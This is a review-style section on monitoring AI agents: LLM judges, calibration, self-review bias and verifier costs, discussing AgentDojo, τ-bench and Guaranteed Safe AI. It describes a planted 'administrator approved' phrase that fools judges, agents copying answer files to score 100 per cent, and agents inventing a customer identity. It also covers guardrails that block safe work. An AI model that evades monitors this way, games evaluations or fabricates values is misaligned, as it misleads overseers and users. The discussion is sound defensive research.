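Ray had 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and dedicated guard models, score the same 132 short instructions from AgentDojo. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were the goals of planted attacks. A standard summary of such scores is the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen compliant item, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models did not consistently have higher AUCs.

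The judges were poor monitors even after their scores were calibrated. With a target of 5 per cent misses, all 23 judges blocked everything, because each calibration half contained too few violations. With a 10 per cent target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of compliant instructions. With a 20 per cent target, it missed 13.8 per cent of violations, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4 per cent, so the test did not establish that it met the target.

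These figures probably understate how well judges can assess a real tool call. The judges saw only the instructions, without the conversation or earlier results, and some attack goals look harmless out of context. The labels recorded where each instruction came from, not whether a person considered it risky. Models from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with the labels.

Results were much better on 60 tool calls that Ray had assembled, some of which covered the personal-data rule. A judge with 7 billion parameters separated violations of that rule from compliant emails with an AUC of 0.98. Over the whole set, with a 10 per cent target, it missed 6.4 per cent of violations, with 3 per cent false blocks. The set is small, and Ray chose the cases. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 85 per cent of violations in this set but only 54 per cent of the AgentDojo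 attacks, with about 10 per cent false blocks in each. A developer who wants to enforce requirement 4 therefore needs error rates measured on emails like the assistant's own.

### What an agent does after a refusal

The analysis so far assumes that the emails do not depend on the monitor's decisions. But an agent may change what it sends after a refusal, and then the judge's error rates no longer determine how the monitor will perform.

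Ray proves this with two hypothetical assistants that behave identically when nothing blocks them. Each first writes an email with a 50% chance of violating the rule, and the judge's score carries no information about whether it does. After a refusal, the first assistant does something harmless, while the second writes another email with the same chance of a violation. A monitor that must catch every violation has to refuse one email from the first assistant and two from the second, so it blocks an average of 0.5 compliant emails per run from the first and 1 from the second. A developer can't tell from recordings made without a monitor which assistant they have.

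If the developer can describe how the agent reacts, a program can compute the best monitor. In a two-step model of an agent that retries, Ray held the risk of a violation at 5 per cent. The best fixed threshold blocked an average of 1.14 compliant proposals per run, while a monitor that remembered the score of the refused proposal blocked 0.55. The second proposal got the same score in every run, but it was far more likely to be a violation if the first had scored high. Nobody has such a model of a real agent, so the developer has to run the agent with the monitor in place.

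Ray did this with a small open model as the agent, in 949 AgentDojo runs per condition. Every run contained a planted instruction.

| Judge in the monitor | Successful attacks | Calls refused | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, threshold 0.7 | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, threshold 0.5 | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The strict monitor stopped most attacks by refusing most calls. In the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a monitor, it refused 85 per cent of calls and cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The reduction from the lighter monitor was not statistically significant across the task groups.

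A second set of 389 runs per condition compared the same tasks with and without each monitor. With the strict monitor, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was absent and 5 only when it was present. For the lighter monitor, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only under a monitor as proof that refusals pushed the agent into new violations. Some may be due to chance, because results varied between repetitions. Without a monitor, 45 attacks on these tasks succeeded the first time and 38 the second.

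Retries also weaken the conformal certificate. An email that the assistant rewrites after a refusal may not resemble the calibration examples, especially if the developer collected those examples without a monitor running.

### Rewording aimed at the judge

Someone who wants a violation to pass can change what the judge reads without changing what the action does, for example by planting a sentence in the email thread claiming that an administrator has already approved the message. The calibration examples did not come from people trying to get low scores, so they are not exchangeable with these cases and the certificate no longer applies.

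Ray bounds the added risk using η, the most that any permitted rewording can raise the miss rate at a single step, whatever the threshold. The risk for a run of *H* steps is at most δ + *H*η. If a certificate guarantees a risk of at most 5 per cent over ten steps and rewording can add two percentage points at each step, the guarantee weakens to 25 per cent. A developer who has proved a limit on η can restore the original guarantee by calibrating to δ/*H* − η instead of δ/*H*, though this causes more false blocks. This requires η to be below δ/*H*, which is one percentage point for a 10 per cent risk over ten steps.

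The measured effects are far larger than that. Ray added the same 16-token phrase, which claimed an administrator's approval, to all 35 attack goals and kept the threshold at 0.5. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 23 to 80 per cent and Amazon's Nova Pro's from 11 to 71. Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 29 to 14 per cent, though the difference could be chance. But when Ray chose the most effective of several phrases against Opus 4.5, misses rose by 28 points among violations it had otherwise flagged. That test used a selected sample, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

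Such experiments can show that η is at least a certain size, but not that it is small, because an attacker may find a phrase that nobody tried. If rewording can give violating emails every score that compliant ones receive, a monitor that relies on the score can avoid all misses only by refusing every email. Adding a second judge may not help much. In one of Ray's tests, also on selected cases, a single rewording got 41 per cent of attack goals past two judges at once.

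Rewording does not weaken the exact parts of the policy, because a sentence claiming that a recipient is approved does not add the recipient to the approved list. In requirement 4, rewording can therefore affect only the judge's decisions about emails to people outside the list. The more of the assistant's correspondence a developer can limit to people on the list, the less the judge has to decide.

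## Why a language model's verdict on its own work is argued to be insufficient

The easiest judge to set up for requirement 4 is the assistant itself, because it is already running and has the whole conversation in its context. The developer can have it check whether each email contains personal data before sending it. Developers similarly use coding agents to review changes that the same agents have just written.

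There are four common ways to have a model check an action, and they differ in what the judge shares with the producer:

| Arrangement | What judge and producer share |
|---|---|
| The model checks its output in the same conversation | weights and conversation |
| A second call to the same model, in a new conversation | weights |
| A different model | probably much of the training data and many of the training methods |
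| A model runs an external checker, such as a test suite or a solver | nothing, for whatever the checker decides |

With an external checker, a program produces the verdict, though the model may still send it the wrong query or misread the result. In the airline system by He and colleagues, for example, a language model writes the plan and a solver accepts or rejects it.

The argument against relying on a model's verdict on its own work has four premises: the verdict is an estimate, not a proof; the producer and the judge share blind spots; the judge reads text that the producer wrote; and a process that optimises against a judge tends to find the judge's errors. The conclusion is that, for an important property, a model's approval should not be the only thing that lets an action through, though it may still be useful evidence.

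### A verdict is an estimate

The proof about the daily cap covers every request that could arrive, whereas a model's verdict covers one case and has an error rate that the developer usually doesn't know. One objection is that people routinely act on good estimates, and that a second look should at least improve on the first.

According to *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Newer results are mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then reconsider their answers without new evidence. Reconsidering lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on a reading test, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference. It helped a lot in other settings. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gained 25.5 percentage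 points on arithmetic, although it also changed 19.1 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones.

A short formula explains much of this variation. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that the second look repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

Llama-3.1-8B started with only about 17 per cent right, so it had many wrong answers to repair and few right ones to spoil. The larger Llama-3.1-70B had the same repair rate on the reading test, 35 per cent, and spoiled only 5.4 per cent of its right answers. But because it started with 89 per cent right, it repaired 122 answers and spoiled 159. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time and repairs 35 per cent of its errors loses accuracy if it spoils more than about 0.35 per cent of its right answers. Similarly, when an agent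 that nearly always complies reviews its own actions, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong refusals than caught violations.

The size of the effect depends on how the request is worded. Zhang tried five instructions on 11 models with the reading test. All five lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful ones lowered it more than the neutral one did. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li, from the same year, in which stronger models corrected a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones did. One plausible reason is that a strong model makes few careless slips, so its remaining errors are ones it can't recognise.

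*Reflection or Re-Generation?* suggests that asking a model to reconsider achieves little because the request contains no information that conflicts with the first answer, so the model in effect generates another answer. The main advantage of an external checker is that a failing test does provide such information.

### Shared blind spots

Where an action appears in a conversation can change how a model rates it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions for correctness or risk, either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had just taken the action. Most comparisons used the same action in both cases.

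When a model rated code patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings rose mainly for the broken patches. In another test, models followed a planted instruction and wrote insecure code. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as their own earlier output. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking it.

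Telling a model that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias was also hard to detect by ordinary testing because, in the coding tests, it mostly disappeared when a model rated another model's patches. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples would therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own actions. Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets as simple and did not study long runs, so the effect on a real agent could be larger or smaller.

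Having the model review its work in a new session seems to help, but less than one would hope. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a new session achieved an F1 score of 28.6 per cent, compared with 21.7 for a second review in the same session. A single review in the same session scored 27.1, which was not significantly different from the new session's score. The first version of the paper claimed that the new session also outperformed the single review, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that the records of one run could not be verified.

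Each of the two single reviews found fewer than 30 per cent of the planted errors. The scoring program matched findings to errors by line number and keywords, so it may have missed some correct findings. Even so, a review that finds so few of the planted errors is weak grounds for approving anything important.

Having a model judge its work in a new conversation removes the original context but keeps the same weights. A different model has different weights, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models tend to make the same mistakes. The overlap is larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. The errors that a more accurate judge still makes may therefore be more similar to the agent's.

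Adding more judges runs into the same difficulty. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If every pair of *n* judges has error correlation ρ, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For ten judges and ρ = 0.21, this gives 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/0.21, or about 4.8, independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a panel that did no better than its best single member. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and models built specifically for such decisions err in the same places, even in each vendor's higher tier.

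A reviewer that shares errors with the agent it reviews is less useful, but still worth having. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote mathematical models of how materials deform, another inspected them against nine physical constraints, and a separate numerical test then checked the results. Adding the inspector raised the share that passed every numerical check from 90 to 95 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 47 to 60 per cent with Kimi K2.5. But the system exported only models that the inspector had approved, so the inspector had approved the 5 and 40 per cent that failed, and only the external test revealed those failures.

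### The producer writes what the judge reads

A judge deciding whether an email contains personal data reads text that the agent wrote. In Ray's tests, adding one phrase that claimed an administrator's approval considerably raised most judges' miss rates. This matters even when the agent isn't trying to deceive, because a model that writes a bad change usually also writes a good-sounding reason for it.

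Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running systems in which one language model proposes changes to a prompt and another, called the Teacher, grades them. The systems logged 13 automatic rejections or reversals. In six of these, the Teacher had approved a change that then lowered the measured results, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. The Teacher could read the proposed text but had no way to observe how it would perform. In another case, a judge of code quality gave four out of five to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised the error handling as defensive.

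One reply is to withhold the agent's explanations and show the judge only the action. This works well for a bank transfer. The agent writes the amount and the account number, but the bank acts on those values, so the agent can't misstate them without changing the payment. It works less well for an email, because the text the judge has to assess might also mislead it.

### Optimising against a judge

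A judge used once may give a wrong answer, but a process that keeps whatever the judge scores highest will also select for the judge's errors. Wahi gives several examples from systems for reviewing contracts, compliance documents and code.

In an early prototype, one model rated codebases from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the first model then returned text with no ratings in it. The program that read the output failed and filled in a 3 for every rating. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric.

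A judge that reads the code can be less accurate than a fixed guess. Suppose the reference scores for four codebases are 2, 3, 3 and 4. A lenient judge that reads the code and answers 4, 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1.25 on average, while answering 3 every time without reading the code is off by 0.5.

In another case, agents scored 100 per cent on 47 contract cases because they had found files with the expected answers and copied them. In a sandbox without those files, they scored 68.1 per cent. A faulty test case exposed the fraud because it required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no honest agent would do. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

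Ordinary error-handling code caused the first of these two incidents and careless file access caused the second, so neither was really a judge's mistake. They show that optimisation can exploit any faulty score, including one that a fixed program computes. A third incident fits the premise better. A judge of written reasons favoured certain keywords, and the optimiser learned to put them in every answer. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

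Even if nobody is optimising the assistant against its judge in this way, an agent that rewrites an email after each refusal is doing a small version of the same search, and a developer who tunes the assistant's prompt to get more approvals is doing a larger one. Wahi acknowledges that the system's own design has this problem. The model that proposes changes gets up to three attempts and remembers the Teacher's objections, so a change accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only be better tailored to those objections.

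The response was to take the final decision away from the judge. The system applies a proposed change only if the Teacher approves it and it passes a set of mechanical checks, which the Teacher cannot override. These checks limit the number of edits, scan for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the new prompt still has the required output format. After applying a change, the system keeps it only if the measured pass rate has not fallen.

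The study also records six rounds of trying to make the code judge agree with the reference scores. Tightening definitions, capping scores for known defects and adding verification steps never raised exact agreement above the initial 46.3 per cent, and by the fifth round it had dropped to 42.6 per cent. In the sixth round, the rubric stayed the same but the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9 per cent.

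This is a field report by one author, and the evidence is thin. All the models came from one family, each pass rate came from a single run, and most test sets had fewer than 20 cases. Neither the systems nor the data are public. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 codebases, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39, so the agreement figures mostly measure how well one model agrees with another.

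### Whether a model can tell which rules need a judge

A developer who accepts these arguments will use fixed checks for the predicates that such checks can decide, and a judge for the rest. Someone has to sort the predicates into these two groups. A firm may have thousands of them, so it may want a language model to do the sorting. Rhodes tested whether models can do this.

The experiment used 832 predicates: 175 from the EU AI Act, 56 from guidance by FINRA (which oversees US brokers), 73 from the rules of a deployed credit agent, 328 from a synthetic set and 200 clear cases from existing benchmarks. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each labelled every predicate as checkable or as needing judgment. Repeating the task with several versions of the instructions and rewordings of the predicates produced about 22,000 labels in total.

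On the clear cases, pairs of models agreed almost perfectly, with κ between 0.92 and 0.99 (0 is what chance would produce). On the regulatory text, κ fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. At least one model dissented on 65 per cent of the AI Act predicates and 52 per cent of the FINRA ones. The models also erred in different directions. The table gives their error rates, some of them worked out from the totals that Rhodes reports:

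| Model | Regulations: judgment called checkable | Regulations: checkable called judgment | Agent rules: judgment called checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

Calling a predicate checkable when it requires judgment is the more dangerous error. GPT-4o almost never made this error on regulations but made it more often than the other three models on the agent's rules, so its results on regulations would have misled a developer choosing a model for the agent. The named fields in the agent's rules, such as the one for customer consent, probably make this error more likely.

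The agent figures rest on only 24 judgment predicates. The rule-set marks 20 of these for grading by both code and a judge, and the other four need judgment alone. GPT-4o classified three of those four as checkable and Opus classified one, so the ranking stays the same, but the percentages depend heavily on how one counts the 20 mixed cases.

Accepting only predicates that all four models call checkable works well when the models make different errors. Of the 33 predicates this selected from regulations, 97 per cent were checkable. Of the 41 it selected from the agent's rules, seven needed judgment, and all four models had misclassified them. Shared blind spots are therefore also a problem when deciding whether to use a judge.

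To test whether vague instructions explained the disagreement, Rhodes tried a longer version with a decision procedure and worked examples. The share of AI Act predicates in dispute fell from 65 to 34 per cent. But on the 71 regulatory predicates where the models newly agreed, they were right only 57.7 per cent of the time, while calling all 71 checkable would have been right 74.6 per cent of the time. A different set of equally correct examples raised the models' accuracy to 75.9 per cent. The longer instructions did not reduce disagreement on the agent's rules.

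### Testing the check instead of asking about it

Another way to test whether a predicate is checkable is to have a model write a check for it and compare the check's answers with those of a reference judge. Rhodes tried this on 173 AI Act predicates, grouped by how well each check agreed with the judge on an initial set of cases. From the lowest group to the highest, agreement on new cases rose from 30 to 77 per cent, but the share of predicates he judged truly checkable did not change.

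That reading is a little too strong. The shares he lists are 55.6, 75.0, 62.8, 62.3 and 79.1 per cent, which don't rise steadily but do end higher than they began. The 43 predicates with perfect initial agreement are better evidence for his view. For 16 of them, the reference judge gave the same verdict on every case, so matching it was easy, and all 16 were checkable. Of the other 27, 67 per cent were checkable, against 62 per cent of all predicates whose verdicts varied. Without the easy cases, then, agreement with the judge was almost no guide to whether a predicate was checkable. A check can match a judge's answers, including the wrong ones, even on a question that needs judgment.

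Rhodes therefore proposes COVER (corroborate-then-verify), which tests how a check behaves:

1. Several models label each predicate, and those that all of them call checkable go first.
2. A model writes a check, consisting of named facts to read from the agent's record and a rule that combines them.
3. The check must do more than restate the predicate as a single fact. It must read fields that the agent can't write, its verdict must change when someone changes a relevant fact, and its verdict must stay the same when someone rewords the record without changing its meaning.
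4. If the check passes, code applies it from then on. Otherwise the predicate goes to a judge.

A check that reads the consent field, which the agent writes, fails at the third step.

With 36 synthetic records, COVER admitted 20 of the agent's 73 predicates and left the other 53 to a judge. Of those 20, 17 were checkable, a precision of 85 per cent. Agreement among the four models had admitted 41, of which 34 were checkable, a precision of 83 per cent. With so few predicates, a difference that small could easily be chance. COVER's main achievement was rejecting five of the seven predicates that the models had jointly got wrong, but it admitted only 17 of the 49 checkable predicates, half as many as agreement alone.

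COVER still relies on models to write the check and fill in the facts. One check treated as fact the judgment that the agent had not given advice on restructuring a debt. Rhodes had the model extract each such fact five times, hoping that judgments would vary more than real facts, but the model made the same judgment every time. A check can also cover only part of a rule. For example, one check tested only one of a rule's three clauses.

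The wider results also need some caution because they again come from a single author, who used one credit agent and models well behind today's. He later added a small reasoning model, which classified 92 per cent of the agent's judgment predicates as checkable, but it has only 14 billion parameters, so its result is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. A model also supplied the reference labels for the regulations. When one person labelled 53 whole FINRA rules instead, the models disagreed about as much as before, but all of them erred mainly on the cautious side. The disagreement therefore seems fairly robust, but the direction of the errors depends on the material.

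### The case for judges

For many judgment predicates, a language model is the only practical check to run on every action. A person can't, for example, read every email before it goes out. Wahi and Rhodes both keep language-model judges for this reason.

Better models should also make judges more accurate, as can changes as simple as asking for reasons before the verdict. In the materials study, the inspector halved the failure rate with the stronger model and cut it by about a quarter with the weaker one. Such improvement weakens the first premise, that a verdict is an estimate, because an estimate with a very low error rate may be enough for many purposes. It helps less with shared errors if more accurate models also make more similar mistakes.

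Fixed rules can also be wrong, and a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time. The airline formula that allowed double compensation for a delay would approve every such payment, whereas a judge that had read the policy in English might object. One of Wahi's mechanical checks set a stricter limit than the proposing model's instructions did, so the system rejected changes that had followed those instructions. Another check, a text-matching test, failed correct answers because they left out boilerplate.

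These errors are a reason to use both the monitor and the judge, and to let the assistant act only when both allow it. The daily cap then holds whatever the judge outputs. The judge may still stop a bad payment that the rules permit, but there will be more false blocks.

In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should reason about the rules they are given. They draw on research in which people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them than when someone else enforces them. In their design, the agent receives the relevant rules before each consequential action, explains whether the action complies, and then proceeds, changes its plan or refers the matter to a person. The strongest argument for this design is that an agent that understands a rule's purpose may apply it to a case the rule's author never considered, which a fixed check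 can't do.

The paper tests the design on a supermarket supply chain, with four scenarios and ten runs of each. The agents decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs, with an average delay of 0.65 seconds per decision. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 99 per cent. The paper doesn't compare the design with an external monitor, so the results don't support its claim that internal reasoning is more robust. All 19 referrals to a person were justified, but this figure leaves out referrals the agents should have made and didn't.

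Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that the same agent may decide differently on another run, that it doesn't retain the rules between sessions, and that a malicious input may persuade it that a forbidden action is allowed. They tested only one domain, and they recommend adding a deterministic layer where an application needs certainty. Such a layer would have been easy to build for the scenarios behind both failed runs. In one, orders above $10,000 needed a person's approval, which a monitor could have enforced with one comparison. In the other, the agent could contact only suppliers on a verified list, which would have taken one lookup. In both runs the agent had the right rules available but reasoned to the wrong decision when given an ambiguously worded request.

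## From permitted actions to safe and useful outcomes

Even if the rules are right, the monitor enforces all of them, and every judgment call is correct, the assistant can still fail its user. It may give up on the task after a refusal, or finish it and cause harm that no rule covers.

### Counting completed tasks and kept rules together

An assistant that does nothing breaks none of the first six requirements, so a count of violations means little without a count of completed tasks. The *safe success rate* combines the two. It is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. If *Rᵢ* is 1 when task *i* ends correctly and *Vᵢ* is 1 when the run breaks a rule (and each is otherwise 0), then over *n* tasks:

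safe success rate = (1/*n*) Σ *Rᵢ*(1 − *Vᵢ*)

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 25 of those 60. Its success rate is 60 per cent and its safe success rate is 35 per cent. A monitor then blocks the violations, and the agent finds a compliant way to finish 10 of the 25 tasks. Both rates are now 45 per cent. Someone who counted only completed tasks would conclude that the monitor had made the agent worse, even though the agent now completes 10 more tasks safely.

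A monitor that refuses only forbidden actions can't lower the safe success rate. It doesn't change compliant runs, and the runs it does change would have counted as zero without it. If the rate falls when a developer adds a monitor, the cause must be false blocks, some other change that came with the monitor, or chance.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) measures caution separately from competence by running each task in two versions that differ in one recorded fact, such as whether an approval exists. It counts violations and safe completions in the risky version and ordinary successes in the harmless one.

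### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured safe success on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, using two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model worked in three arrangements. In the baseline, it called tools directly. In the second, the same model also acted as planner and verifier, and the verifier could reject a proposed call and give a reason. The third added the airline's or shop's rules to the verifier's instructions. Each model ran every task three times in each arrangement, for 2,970 runs in all.

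An audit script marked a run as a violation if the agent changed data before verifying the customer's identity, did not get the customer's explicit confirmation, or used made-up values. In the paper's main result, the verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of non-compliant proposals, but in most settings fewer than 5 per cent of tasks ended both correctly and without a violation.

| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules |
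|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the table, the safe success rate was close to zero without a verifier, and adding one left it unchanged or raised it slightly. These results don't support the summary by Dantas and colleagues, who say the study shows that enforcement reduces the safe success rate and give that claim their lowest certainty rating.

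Sah and colleagues give two reasons for the low rates, one of which is that agents invented identifiers. In one shop task, the customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for a customer called John Doe with the zip code 12345. The search tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task and received full marks. For GPT-OSS-20B, 93.7 per cent of shop runs contained a violation of this type.

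The verifier's instructions probably contributed. They required it to approve every search for a customer's identity, because an agent needs such searches to identify anyone, and the invented name was used in one of them. This may also explain the 94 per cent figure, which comes from a single setting, GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. At that interception rate, about one in 17 violating proposals would get through. An average run there had only about 26 model calls, shared among planner, actor and verifier, so the verifier and the audit script were probably counting different things.

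The other explanation is that agents rarely recover from a refusal. In nearly 85 per cent of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative. But these models also failed most tasks when nothing was refused, and a refusal by itself seems to have reduced success only slightly. Across the two arrangements with a verifier, 21.3 per cent of runs with no rejections or tool errors succeeded, compared with 18.7 per cent of runs with rejections alone and 7.7 per cent of runs with both.

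The results may also depend heavily on the set-up. With a limit of 15 turns, GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21 per cent of shop tasks in the main experiment but 3.2 per cent in a separate series of runs. The researchers warn against comparing the two because the simulated customers behaved randomly, but chance seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the baseline. Sah and colleagues suggest replacing part of it with a program that rejects any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result. To catch John Doe, the program would also have to check names against what the customer had written. They did not test the program, but its rule is exact and concerns recorded facts, so no language model would have to judge whether it was met.

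### When blocking helps the agent finish

Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of these figures. They cite a benchmark in which the best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks while obeying every safety constraint, though no monitor was blocking its actions. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) also reports that agents had difficulty completing tasks within the rules on a newer benchmark. The best configuration, a Claude 5 model running in Claude Code, succeeded on 67.2 per cent of cases. It scored 97.7 per cent where only its final decision counted, but 60 to 66 per cent where it also had to meet conditions such as completing the required checks and making the right calls.

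In other experiments, a monitor raised the success rate. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline benchmark whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. Of the failures they observed, 78 per cent left the database in the wrong state without an error message. They added four gates that checked each change against the database and refused it if it broke a rule.

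With GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain (30.8 to 43.1 per cent). Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused an action, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. In these tasks, a forbidden change makes the final state wrong, so an agent that breaks the rule also fails the task. Refusing the change leaves the database intact and gives the agent a reason to try something else. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, though the researchers did not repeat that experiment.

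In one task, a customer misstates the facts to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates, and in at most one without them. The gate checks the booking record, whereas a model may rely on what the customer says.

The gates differed greatly in quality. The cancellation gate refused 161 requests, all correctly, while the baggage gate refused 42, only two correctly. In one task the agent kept repeating a blocked request and never succeeded. The gates also did not help in a shop whose tools already enforced their own rules. The researchers wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on a fixed set of tasks, so it is unclear how well the gates would work on new tasks.

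Better evidence that guardrails reduce useful work comes from experiments by He and colleagues. Besides their own system, they tested three existing guardrails with four models on three sets of tasks, which gives 36 comparisons with an unguarded agent. The safe success rate was lower with the guardrail in 27 of them, higher in 8 and equal in one. With Claude Opus 4.6 on the shop tasks, it fell from 46.5 per cent to between 29.8 and 38.6 per cent, depending on the guardrail. Many of the differences amount to a task or two, and the researchers were testing rivals to their own system. But since correct refusals can't lower the safe success rate, the larger drops suggest that the guardrails blocked safe actions or disrupted the agent in some other way.

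With their own system, the agent completed more tasks without a violation than the unguarded agent did in every setting, though it sometimes completed fewer tasks overall. On the office-work tasks, Opus alone completed 30.2 per cent, but only 11.6 per cent without a violation. With the system, it completed 18.6 per cent, all without a violation.

Another system, *Sapien* (2026), generates a separate policy for each task. Agents succeeded in slightly fewer office-work runs with these policies (43 of 80) than without them (45). The policies often did harm when the generator, which can't see the agent's working environment, wrongly guessed what the data or the steps would look like. How much a monitor reduces task success therefore seems to depend on how well its rules fit the work and whether the agent has another way to continue after a refusal.

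### Harm that no rule mentions

Even a task that counts as a safe success can hurt the user. Suppose the user has 1,500 in the bank and asks the assistant to pay a builder 900. The user approves the transfer and the assistant makes it. The next day rent of 1,000 falls due, the user's salary arrives late, and the bank rejects the rent payment. The transfer was below the daily cap, had the right approval, and broke none of the first six requirements.

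The assistant's trace is the same whether the salary arrives on time or not, so no check of the trace can settle whether the transfer did harm. That takes a model of consequences, which describes what is likely to happen after each action and what would have happened without it. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme, describes one form such a requirement could take: an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For an action *x* and a limit ε:

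P(harm | *x*) − P(harm | nothing) ≤ ε

If the salary is late in 5 per cent of months, paying the builder raises the probability of missing the rent from 0 to 5 per cent. With ε at 1 per cent, the monitor blocks the payment, but it would allow it if the salary were late in only 0.5 per cent of months. The formula is exact in both cases, but the decision depends on a probability that has to come from a model of the employer's payroll.

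### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes making such models part of the proof. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) summarises the proposal's three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model.

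For example, suppose the specification for a water tank is that the level never exceeds 10. In the world model, the pump adds one unit a minute when it is on, and users draw between zero and one unit a minute. The controller turns the pump on only when the level is at most 8, so the level can reach at most 9 a minute later. Above 8, the pump is off and the level can't rise. A tank that starts at 5 therefore never goes above 9.

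The set of levels up to 9 is a *certificate* here, an object that makes the proof easy to check once someone has found it. Finding certificates is much harder for a power grid than for a tank. Ammann's plan has AI systems search for them and a small trusted program check them. Even if an AI system searches dishonestly or carelessly, it does no damage, because the program rejects bad certificates.

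But if rain falls into the tank, the level can pass 10 while the theorem remains true. The world model left out rain.

### Objections to the world model

Critics doubt that anyone can supply a good enough world model for the harms that matter most, partly because science has no complete set of rules for them. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to people, the model would have to predict what the sequence does inside a human body. Hatfield-Dodds says that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to formally verify that what they make is safe for humans. He calls this "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't yet know what much of the material in human cells does.

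Even with complete rules, we would still need accurate data about the starting situation. The rules for the user's bank account are simple, but the assistant has no data on whether the employer's payroll system is about to fail. For a virus, the missing data would include the state of the body it infects, in far more detail than anyone can measure.

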